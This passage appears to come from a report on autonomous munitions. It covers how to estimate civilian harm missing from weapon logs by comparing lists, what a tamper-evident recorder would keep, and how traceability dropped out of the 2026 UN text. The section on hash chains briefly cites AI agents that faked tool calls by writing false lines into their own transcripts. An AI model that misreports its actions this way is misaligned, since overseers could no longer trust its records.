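An army that can't visit a random sample may still have two incomplete lists of harmful strikes. Suppose that in a different campaign, military sources show 40 cases and outside reports show 60, with 20 on both lists, for a total of 80 different cases.

Of the 60 cases in outside reports, 20 also appear in the military files, so the military caught one-third of them. If it caught the same share of all harmful strikes, its 40 cases are one-third of the total:

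40 × 60 / 20 = 120

About 40 harmful strikes would then be on neither list. Allowing only for chance, the 95% range for the estimated total of 120 is roughly 90 to 150. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many in a second catch are already marked. Researchers studying human populations usually call it multiple systems estimation.

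The estimate also depends on several assumptions:

- Appearing on one list doesn't make a strike more or less likely to appear on the other.
- On at least one of the lists, every harmful strike had the same chance of appearing.
- Both lists cover the same area and period and use the same definition of harm.
- Every entry is a real case, and analysts have correctly identified which entries refer to the same strike.

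Weapon records are particularly hard to match because a munition's log has at best a place and a time, whereas lists of war dead usually contain names. If clock errors caused analysts to overlook five of the 20 matches, they would estimate 160 cases (40 × 60 / 15) instead of 120. False reports also raise the estimate. If 10 of the cases that appear only in outside reports never happened, the correct estimate is 100 (40 × 50 / 20).

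The result is a number of strikes, not deaths, and unrecorded strikes may well kill fewer people each than recorded ones. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) addresses a similar problem at sea by estimating both the number of unrecorded incidents and their characteristics, such as how many people died.

### When both lists catch the same cases

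The first two assumptions are the hardest to defend, because some strikes are easier for everyone to notice. Suppose the true total is 200, made up of 50 large strikes in towns and 150 small ones in the countryside:

| | True number | Military list | Outside list | Both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large strikes | 50 | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| Small strikes | 150 | 10 | 30 | 2 |
| All | 200 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

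The bottom row has the same 40, 60 and 20 as before, so the formula again gives 120, although the true number is 200. The large strikes account for most of the overlap, which makes both lists look more complete than they are. An analyst who knows the size of each strike can estimate the two groups separately, which gives 30 × 30 / 18 = 50 large strikes and 10 × 30 / 2 = 150 small ones. This corrects the total only if the analyst has identified the characteristic that made some strikes easier to notice.

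The lists themselves do not reveal how strongly they depend on each other. Let θ be the odds that a case in the outside reports is also in the military files, divided by the same odds for a case that outside reports missed. If the lists are independent, θ is 1. The number of cases on neither list is then 40 × θ, and the total is

80 + 40 × θ

| θ | Cases on neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 100 |
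| 1 | 40 | 120 |
| 2 | 80 | 160 |
| 3 | 120 | 200 |
| 5 | 200 | 280 |

Every row fits the two lists perfectly. The earlier range of 90 to 150 allowed only for chance, so it excludes 200, even though 200 is correct if θ is 3.

Two military sources that use the same sensor are the worst pair to compare. Suppose a munition's log and an analyst's damage report both rely on its camera, and 120 strikes harmed civilians. In 90 of them, the victims were under roofs, so the camera showed harm in only 30. The log flags 20 of those 30 and the analyst flags 15, with 10 on both lists. The formula gives

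20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The figure of 30 covers only strikes in which the camera could show harm. The other 90 could not appear on either list. Comparing the lists can show how many visible cases both the software and the analyst missed. But someone who takes 30 as the total will conclude that the log recorded two-thirds of harmful strikes, when it recorded one-sixth. Hospital registers or interviews with families would make a much better second list.

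### What happened when researchers counted war deaths this way

Researchers have long used list comparison to study war. *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019) mentions earlier uses in Guatemala, Bosnia, Timor-Leste and Colombia. Prosecutors have also relied on it at the trials of Slobodan Milošević, the former president of Yugoslavia, and Efraín Ríos Montt, the former ruler of Guatemala.

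The American Bar Association interviewed refugees from Kosovo and listed 1,528 civilian deaths between 20 March and 22 June 1999. Human Rights Watch also interviewed refugees and listed 685 deaths for the same period, 108 of which were on both lists. The simple formula gives an estimated total of 1,528 × 685 / 108, or about 9,691 deaths. Two further lists, from other interviews and from exhumations, bring the number of documented deaths to 4,400.

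Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, obtained that figure of 9,691 by assuming that the two interview lists were independent. They then tried an earlier study's assumption about how all four lists interact. It gave an estimate of 16,941 from the same 4,400 deaths, with a 95% range of 5,304 to 28,579. They prefer the lower figure because they can give reasons for its assumption. The two organisations interviewed in similar places and made no apparent effort to include or avoid each other's witnesses, whereas few people could say whether an assumption about how four lists interact is plausible.

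Even the preferred assumption may be slightly wrong. Human Rights Watch chose some locations because it had heard of abuses there, so a death on its list may also have been more likely to reach the American Bar Association. If θ was about 1.4, the estimate rises to 12,942. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise researchers not to publish a total if they cannot justify an assumption from what they know about the lists. That seems right for weapon records too, and it would exclude most totals estimated by comparing a log with a report based on the same video.

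The longest dispute concerns Peru, where the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement, fought the state in the 1980s and 1990s. In 2003 the country's truth commission estimated 69,280 deaths from 21,951 documented victims. It had six lists of victims, but almost all the documented Shining Path killings appeared only on the commission's own list. With so little overlap, its statisticians could not estimate those killings directly, so they estimated the deaths caused by both sides together and subtracted their estimate of those caused by the state.

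Rendón argued in *A Discrete Choice Approach to Estimating Armed Conflicts’ Casualties* (2012) that a projection was unfeasible because so many killings were known from only one source. He later published an estimate of about 48,000 deaths. Manrique-Vallier and Ball (2019), in *Reality and risk*, replied that his figure for Shining Path killings was lower than the number already documented, and that his method suffered from selection bias. An estimate below the documented count can't be right, although Ball was defending his own results, having worked on the 2003 study. Rendón's objection to the original method is stronger than his alternative. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues themselves list serious weaknesses in the 2003 study, including its reliance on subtraction.

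The researchers' new analysis added a government list of 20,468 victims, which raised the number of documented deaths to 34,962. So the commission was right that thousands of deaths were missing from its lists. The new estimates were 58,234 under conservative choices (95% range 56,741 to 61,289) and 65,958 under more liberal ones (61,462 to 75,387). The two ranges do not overlap, although they come from the same researchers and lists.

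The Peruvian lists also show that an estimate can be too high. A first estimate that did not separate regions gave a total of 80,562. Dividing the country into 12 regions cut the estimate of killings by the state from 33,840 to 17,621. When lists concentrate on different places or victims, they overlap too little and the estimated total is too high. To avoid choosing regions that produced a convenient answer, two of the researchers later ran the calculations while the third redrew the map without seeing the results.

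In Gaza, a team led by Jamaluddine compared three lists and estimated 64,260 deaths from injuries up to 30 June 2024. Spagat and colleagues object that two of the lists came from the Ministry of Health, so the result was not fully independent of the official count, and that plausible models of the same data gave ranges spanning 47,457 to 88,332. eRaider, a commentary site hostile to the estimate, argues that different spellings of names hid many matches and inflated the total. Missed matches do inflate such estimates, but the household survey, which did not need to match names between lists, found a similar shortfall in the official count (about 35%, compared with about 39% from the lists). Two methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to agree so closely by accident, though they covered slightly different periods.

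### Why a better model of the record cannot fill the gap

Without site visits or a second list, an analyst might try to predict the missing cases from the 1,000 records alone. A program could learn what the 10 harmful strikes had in common and search the other 990 for the same pattern.

Suppose all 10 involved a stuck steering fin. The program would learn to associate harm with stuck fins and would find no more stuck fins. If the other 119 harmful strikes hit farm trucks and unseen bystanders, their records would look like those of successful attacks, because the weapon would have logged the same misreading of the image that caused the harm. Every such strike in the training data is labeled "harmless", so the program has no correctly labeled example to learn from.

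Let h be the share of strikes that harm civilians and s the share of those that the record shows. The record reveals only their product:

h × s = 0.01

Ten flagged strikes in 1,000 could mean that h is 1% and s is 100%, that h is 12.9% and s is about 8%, or that h is 50% and s is 2%. No test on the record can distinguish these pairs. A hundred times as much data would not help, because 1,000 flagged strikes in 100,000 would give a more precise estimate of the product of h and s but leave each as uncertain as before. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues describe the same obstacle in counting the dead, where researchers must estimate both the size of the population and the chance of being missed from one observed total.

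Missing records distort an estimate much less if their loss was unrelated to civilian harm. Suppose a bad batch of memory chips wiped 100 of the 1,000 records, regardless of what the munitions hit. The other 900 would still be representative of the whole, and nine flagged strikes among them would suggest about 10 in 1,000. If jamming wiped the records, an analyst could correct for it by estimating harm separately in jammed and unjammed areas, provided that within each area the loss was unrelated to harm. But if munitions that hit buildings lose their records and also kill the people inside, the surviving records come from the safer strikes, and scaling them up would underestimate the harm.

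### Reporting results under several miss rates

An army that has only the record can still report how many strikes were harmful under different assumed miss rates. If 10 strikes were flagged, the total is 10 / (1 − m), where m is the fraction of harmful strikes that the record fails to flag.

| Assumed miss rate | Harmful strikes | Share of 1,000 engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 1% |
| 50% | 20 | 2% |
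| 80% | 50 | 5% |
| 90% | 100 | 10% |
| 95% | 200 | 20% |
| 98% | 500 | 50% |

The estimated total rises steeply at high miss rates. An increase from 90% to 95% doubles it, so a miss rate given only as "about 90%" leaves the total very uncertain. The studies of crewed strikes in Afghanistan and Iraq suggest that rates this high are realistic, though a munition's software may miss a smaller or larger share.

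A commander may not need to know the exact number of harmful strikes. Suppose the army has decided to withdraw the munition if more than 5% of its strikes harm civilians. According to the table, the harm rate passes 5% once the record misses more than 80% of harmful strikes. The 100 random visits put the miss rate between 87% and 95%, so the army should withdraw the munition even though the number of harmful strikes could be anywhere from 79 to 206. To keep using it without the visits, the commander would have to argue that the record catches at least a fifth of harmful strikes, and others could challenge that claim directly.

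Researchers can also combine the rows by weighting some miss rates more than others. Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for Gaza in *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation*. They divided the reported deaths by a reporting rate, the share of true deaths that reached the official count, and let that rate vary over a range based on earlier studies. This gives a single estimate with a range that reflects uncertainty about reporting. It is easier to use than a table, but for a new weapon there may be no earlier studies to supply the weights, and readers can mistake a range based on guesses for a measurement.

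The table cannot provide a useful estimate if the record shows no harmful strikes, because zero divided by any number is zero. At a miss rate of 95%, a weapon that had harmed civilians in 20 strikes would have about a one-in-three chance of recording none of them. With 58 harmful strikes, the chance would still be about one in 20.

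## What would a more complete recorder keep, and what do the rules require?

An army can fit its weapons with better recorders so that it doesn't have to guess their miss rate. Much of what it would need is cheap. The useful data from a 20-minute flight fit on an ordinary memory card, and a 32-byte code sent by radio can later show whether anyone has altered the file. But no current rule clearly requires an army to fit such a recorder. American policy says that people should be able to audit AI, but it doesn't list what a weapon must log. In September 2026, governments at the United Nations removed the word "traceability" from a text on autonomous weapons.

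### What each part would repair

The hypothetical munition that hit the farm truck sent one line, "truck 0.91, impact, success". Suppose its designers want the next version to leave better evidence.

Designers of a more complete recorder would start with the images. Uncompressed video of the whole flight would not fit on a cheap memory card, but they could keep compressed video and add one uncompressed frame every second. The video would show movement, and the uncompressed frames would preserve small details that compression can blur.

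The recorder should also keep the detections the software rejects. The munition attacks only objects that score above 0.80, but it can log objects that score much lower, say above 0.05. The log would then show that the truck had scored 0.62 two seconds before the attack. The designers could also add labels for things the munition must never attack, such as "person" and "farm vehicle". An investigator could search the log for these labels, and the munition could abort an attack when it detects one of these things.

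| Stored data | Size for a 20-minute flight |
|---|---|
| Compressed video (a hundredth of the original size) | 2.2 GB |
| One uncompressed frame a second | 7.5 GB |
| 200 possible detections in each frame, at 100 bytes each | 0.7 GB |
| One status entry a second, at 100 bytes each | 0.0001 GB |
| Total | 10.4 GB |

The status entries are by far the smallest item, and they fix a serious problem. Without them, a gap in the log could mean either that the field was empty or that the camera had failed. The Afghan casualty forms had the same fault when they showed zero for sites that nobody had visited. With status entries, the recorder writes a numbered line every second with the time, the position and the state of the camera and software, even if nothing has happened. If lines 840 and 853 survive but the twelve between them do not, an investigator knows that twelve seconds of the log are missing.

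A regular "still running" line in the log does not prove that the detector works. The pedestrian detector that failed without warning in driving tests would probably have passed this check every time. A designer could also have the software run the detector on a stored picture of a person once a minute and log the score. This would reveal a detector that had stopped finding people altogether, but not one that misses them in smoke.

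The log also needs the exact software version, its settings and the time of any switch between programs, so that engineers can replay the munition's decisions on the saved images.

All of this is lost if the explosion destroys the card, so the munition has to send some data before it explodes. Over a one-megabit-per-second link, the full 10.4 gigabytes would take about 23 hours to send, but a compressed 50-kilobyte picture would take 0.4 seconds. The munition could therefore send one picture when it selects a target and another just before impact, each with the matching detections and positions. An officer who saw the first picture might notice the person beside the truck.

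Recording the result of a strike requires a sensor that survives the explosion. Suppose a second drone films from directly above, and the warhead's fragments can injure people up to 30 metres away. With a 40-degree lens and an ordinary widescreen picture, the drone must fly about 150 metres up to keep that whole area in view. A person half a metre wide would appear about nine pixels wide, enough to notice but perhaps not to tell a child from an adult. The drone would also have to stay for several minutes after the explosion, since injured people may crawl out of a building or neighbours may run in.

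### How a hash chain shows that someone changed the log

Even a full record is weak evidence if the army could have edited it. A hash function helps reveal edits by turning a file of any length into a short code, which is 32 bytes long in a common version called SHA-256. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code.

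A hash chain links the entries in a log so that each code depends on everything before it:

1. The recorder calculates a code from the first entry.
2. It joins that code to the second entry and calculates a new code from the two together.
3. It repeats this for every later entry, so that h(n) = H(h(n−1), entry n), where H is the hash function and h(n) is the code after entry n.
4. It sends the latest code to somebody outside the unit, who keeps it.

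The table shows what happens if an officer later changes 0.62 to 0.92 to make the munition's confidence look higher. The codes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Original entry | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Launch 14:02 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| Truck 0.62 | 90ab | e45d |
| Truck 0.91 | 2f38 | 1b70 |
| Impact, success | d5c4 | 88f2 |

The officer changed only the second entry, but every code from there on is different. The outside copy is essential because an officer who controls the whole file can recalculate all the codes and leave a log that looks consistent. If someone else already holds d5c4, they can still detect the change. Comparing the log with the outside copy also reveals a deleted entry and, if the outsider knows how many entries there should be, a log that someone has cut short.

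If the outsider holds only the last code, a mismatch shows that the log changed but not what changed. Codes sent once a minute would narrow the change down to a single minute of the log. The codes can't restore the original entry, so the army would still need a second copy of the log.

A hash function can also identify software more reliably than a version number. If engineers patch a program at the front line and forget to update its version number, the hash of the program file will still change.

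However, a hash chain cannot show anything that the sensors never captured or the software never logged. The person beside the farm truck appears in none of the four entries, yet the codes will still match. The chain also protects entries that were false from the start. The OpenAI agents that faked tool calls wrote false lines into their own transcripts, and a hash calculated afterwards would have shown only that those lines were unchanged since then. A designer can reduce this risk by connecting the recorder directly to the camera, so that the targeting software cannot alter the images before the recorder saves them.

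### Two proposals for recorders

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann applied hashes to arms control. They wanted to ban autonomous weapons, but a ban would be hard to verify because a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical and may differ only in their software. They therefore proposed that states keep evidence that a person had ordered each attack.

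A state would store the sensor data that the operator saw and a record of the operator's command. It would keep both secret and give an international body only a hash, which is a code computed from them. If inspectors later questioned an attack, the state would hand over the data and the command record, and the inspectors would check that they still matched the hash.

This would also work for autonomous weapons that remain legal, with the munition's images and decisions in place of the operator's command. It would not cover an attack for which the state never deposits a code. One remedy would be to deposit a code at every launch, which commits the state to producing a record or explaining why it has none. A government that does not want to reveal how many munitions it launches could combine each day's codes into one and deposit that instead.

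In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously log what the robot's sensors detected, its internal state and its decisions, with the time of each, so that accident investigators could work out why the robot had hurt someone.

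They also stressed that flight recorders made aviation safer because independent investigators examine them and airlines act on the findings. The comparison with weapons is weakest here, because an airline cannot normally refuse to hand over a recorder after a crash, whereas an army usually owns the weapon and the recorder and runs the investigation.

The proposals complement each other because Winfield and Jirotka's recorder deals better with missing data, while Gubrud and Altmann's deposited codes deal better with a state that might edit the data. An army could adopt only one of them, but a record is poor evidence if it is nearly empty or if anyone can rewrite it.

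### Objections from the battlefield

Weight is a good reason not to fit a recorder that survives the explosion. Aircraft recorders typically weigh several kilograms, more than many small drones can lift. A memory card weighs under a gram, but it sits close to the warhead. The munition could release the card in a small padded case just before impact, but somebody would have to find it, probably in enemy territory. For one-way weapons, sending back a few pictures seems more practical.

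The drone has to break radio silence to send them. A burst in the last second gives away little, since the explosion will reveal the drone's position anyway. But jamming tends to be heaviest near valuable targets, and a drone flying low may have hills between it and the receiver, so some bursts won't arrive. When one doesn't, the launch station should record the result as "unknown" and list the launch for review.

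An enemy who captures a dud could learn the target list, the route and perhaps the launch point from its records. Encryption can address this risk. If the munition carries a key that only encrypts data and the decryption key stays at base, even someone who takes the computer apart cannot read what it has already stored. Encryption would also prevent investigators in the attacked country from reading the records, as it would have in Zaporizhzhia. A neutral body could hold a second decryption key, if governments trusted such a body enough.

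Cost matters most for the second drone. A memory card adds a few dollars to a munition that may cost several hundred, but sending an observer drone with every attack could double the number of drones and crews. An army could instead send observer drones with a randomly chosen tenth of its munitions. If it made 1,000 strikes, footage of 100 would show roughly how often the log misses harm that is visible from the air, but it would not help a family hurt in one of the other 900.

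Armies may also object that a good record can incriminate them, though they are less likely to say this openly. Rules have to address this objection because better engineering does not.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The US directive on autonomous weapons, DoDD 3000.09 of 2023, includes traceability among the Pentagon's principles for AI. Under this principle, the relevant personnel should understand the technology, how its makers developed it and how to operate it, and people should be able to audit its methods, data sources and documentation. In context, the data sources are mainly those behind the software, such as training images. A manufacturer could satisfy much of this before the weapon's first flight, even if the munition recorded only one line per attack.

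Other parts of the directive come closer to requiring a log. It says that weapons should complete engagements within the time and area that commanders intended, or else end the engagement or seek further input from an operator. Testing can show that a weapon usually does this, but confirming that it did so in a particular engagement requires a record of its position and the time. The directive also calls for Pentagon standards for collecting data from fielded weapons, and those standards could require such a record.

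A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive, but no revised version seems to have appeared by late November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that the Pentagon has also set up a working group on autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether that group is drafting the update.

### How traceability dropped out of the UN text

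Governments discuss international rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted provisions that a future agreement might contain.

Human Rights Watch reports that the final text removes references to traceability, a term that had already been dropped and restored in earlier drafts. The group's draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains no reference to traceability, logs or stored data. Participants in an online consultation the next month complained that earlier language on traceability was missing, according to Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026). In March, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups,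 argued that people cannot adequately understand a weapon's effects without traceability. The term was back by July, and ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) cites a paragraph of that month's draft that required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate, and calls it essential.

Even without the word, several limits in the December draft would be hard to enforce without a log. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own, and the weapon should not be able to change its mission settings significantly without a person. If a commander allows two attacks and the munition makes three, there would be no evidence of the third without a record or a witness.

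At their final meeting, which began on 31 August, the experts disagreed about what traceability meant. The British delegation said that none of the disputed terms had a distinct legal meaning. In its view, "traceable" generally refers to reconstructing an AI system's life cycle, data and decision logic, rather than tracing a weapon to an accountable person. It suggested simply using "explainability", according to the United Nations' machine-made transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Mexico, Peru and Spain wanted to keep traceability, while Australia and others wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently" before some of the terms.

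The British point has some merit, because a state could claim traceability just by pointing to a well-documented training set. Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, proposed replacing the label with a concrete duty. The paragraph on investigations would say that states should retain records "such as operational logs" sufficient to recount and review how the weapons functioned.

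This seems to have been the proposal closest to a recorder requirement, but it would have left a large gap, because a log can record how a weapon functioned without showing what it did to people. The line "truck 0.91, impact, success" arguably already meets the proposed standard. Requiring states to keep the raw sensor data as well would have made the proposal much stronger, but harder to agree on.

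Another United Nations transcript shows that on Thursday 3 September the chair circulated a revision that kept the disputed terms and clarified them. The group finished in the early hours of Saturday with a text that no longer contained those terms. The official date of adoption is Friday 4 September, presumably because the chair had proposed stopping the clock when talks overran.

AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that the text was not public the next day. The most useful public list of deletions comes from Human Rights Watch. The table compares that list and the chair's remarks on investigations with the December draft.

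| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Text adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Absent (restored by July 2026) | Removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in design, development and use | References to design and development removed |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Reference removed |
| Scope | International law, especially the law of war | Only the law of war |
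| Investigations | States must ensure effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report possible violations | Chair shortened the paragraph on 3 September; final wording unclear |

Human Rights Watch says some states, including Russia and the United States, weakened the text by insisting on changes. Austria also complained of last-minute changes from a few delegations. Neither says which government removed traceability from the text. Removing the words "design and development" may matter as much for record-keeping, because an army cannot easily add a recorder to a munition that has no room, power or data connection for one.

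The chair also stated for the record which weapons the text covers. A particular formation of vehicles chosen by personnel counts as a specific group of targets, but a general class of objects does not, so a weapon that makes its own choice within that class is still autonomous. On that reading, the text would cover a drone sent to find any propane tank. It would probably not cover the American CBU-105 bomb, because a person picks the group of vehicles. A logging rule based on this definition could therefore leave the attacks of all 40 of the bomb's submunitions unrecorded.

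### The mandate of November 2026

The treaty's members hold a review conference every five years. The latest opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November with an agreement to continue talks for two more years. Countries will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will recommend whether the result should be legally binding, Anews reports.

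The United States opposed binding rules. It had proposed non-binding guidelines that would have taken five years to draft, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. In the September talks, it also sought flexibility on human judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

Russia went further in September, telling a preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the November conference. Diplomats accused it of deliberate obstruction but said the American delegates had looked for wording everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași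 sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of The Guardian's report.

The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and limits the rest. In its August paper, it also asked for a rule confining these weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. To support this, it gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before the strike.

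That rule would also make records more useful. An investigator can identify a tank from a good image but often cannot tell who is using a bus that day. If the weapon attacks only objects that are military because of what they are, the investigator can check more of its decisions from the images.

Campaigners were more critical. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Together with Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, it had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). A coalition of 50 states led by Ireland had proposed something similar, with 25 days of negotiation in 2027.

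The number of states counted as supporting new rules depends on the proposal. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in favour of moving to negotiations under this treaty. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 that support some kind of legally binding instrument (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The Red Cross says 163 states backed a call in the UN General Assembly's First Committee in October to negotiate an instrument. Under the consensus rule, none of these majorities can force a decision.

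None of the reports on the mandate mentions logs. A recorder requirement might be easier to agree on than a ban, since it would not stop anyone from fielding a weapon, and Utrecht University has already written a sentence that delegates could strengthen. Secrecy would probably be the main obstacle. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said before the September text was adopted that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data. An army could keep its own logs without sharing either, but letting outsiders replay a weapon's decisions would be much more contentious, because they would need the software.

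### Does the duty to investigate require records?

The Geneva Conventions already oblige states to search for people suspected of grave breaches, the most serious violations, and bring them before a court. Additional Protocol I, which the United States has not ratified, requires states to make their commanders prevent and report breaches. The Red Cross's study of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally, concludes that states must investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their own forces.

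In the September talks, Ukraine said the duty to have effective means of investigation reflects customary law and is not purely an internal matter for each state. The chair then shortened the relevant paragraph to avoid "dictating or interfering in internal matters". Turkey said it understood the final text to create no new legal obligations. The text is therefore a weak basis for claiming that states must keep logs.

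The duty to investigate suspected crimes arguably implies a duty to keep engagement records. If a state must investigate, it should not be free to build a weapon whose attacks nobody can investigate. An artillery crew knows where it aimed and can testify. When a munition chooses its own target, there may be nobody who can testify to that choice, so the log has to replace missing testimony as well as supplement any that exists.

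One argument against a legal requirement to keep fuller records is that the law gives states wide discretion over evidence. Nobody thinks an army breaks the law because its rifles have no cameras. Another is that the duty to investigate covers only suspected violations, and most civilian harm may involve none. In US policy, Instruction 3000.17 does cover lawful harm, but it does not specify what weapons should record.

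The second argument seems stronger as a reading of current law. A state would find it hard to defend deleting video after learning of a possible war crime. Never having recorded the video is easier to defend, which gives armies an unfortunate reason to record less.

The duty to take precautions before an attack may be a better basis for requiring logs. Commanders must do what is feasible to verify that a target is military and to spare civilians. After a hundred attacks with a munition, a commander who does not know what it hit will struggle to justify the risk of the next one. The duty does not require any particular recorder, but a commander's ignorance is harder to excuse if a memory card would have reduced it.

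Keeping more data would not be enough if investigations begin only when someone suspects a violation. In the hypothetical campaign of 1,000 strikes, the roughly 119 whose harm was missing from the log would prompt an inquiry only if a villager, a hospital or a journalist reported them, even if the raw images were archived. A rule meant to find those strikes would have to require someone to examine a random sample of the attacks that looked successful.
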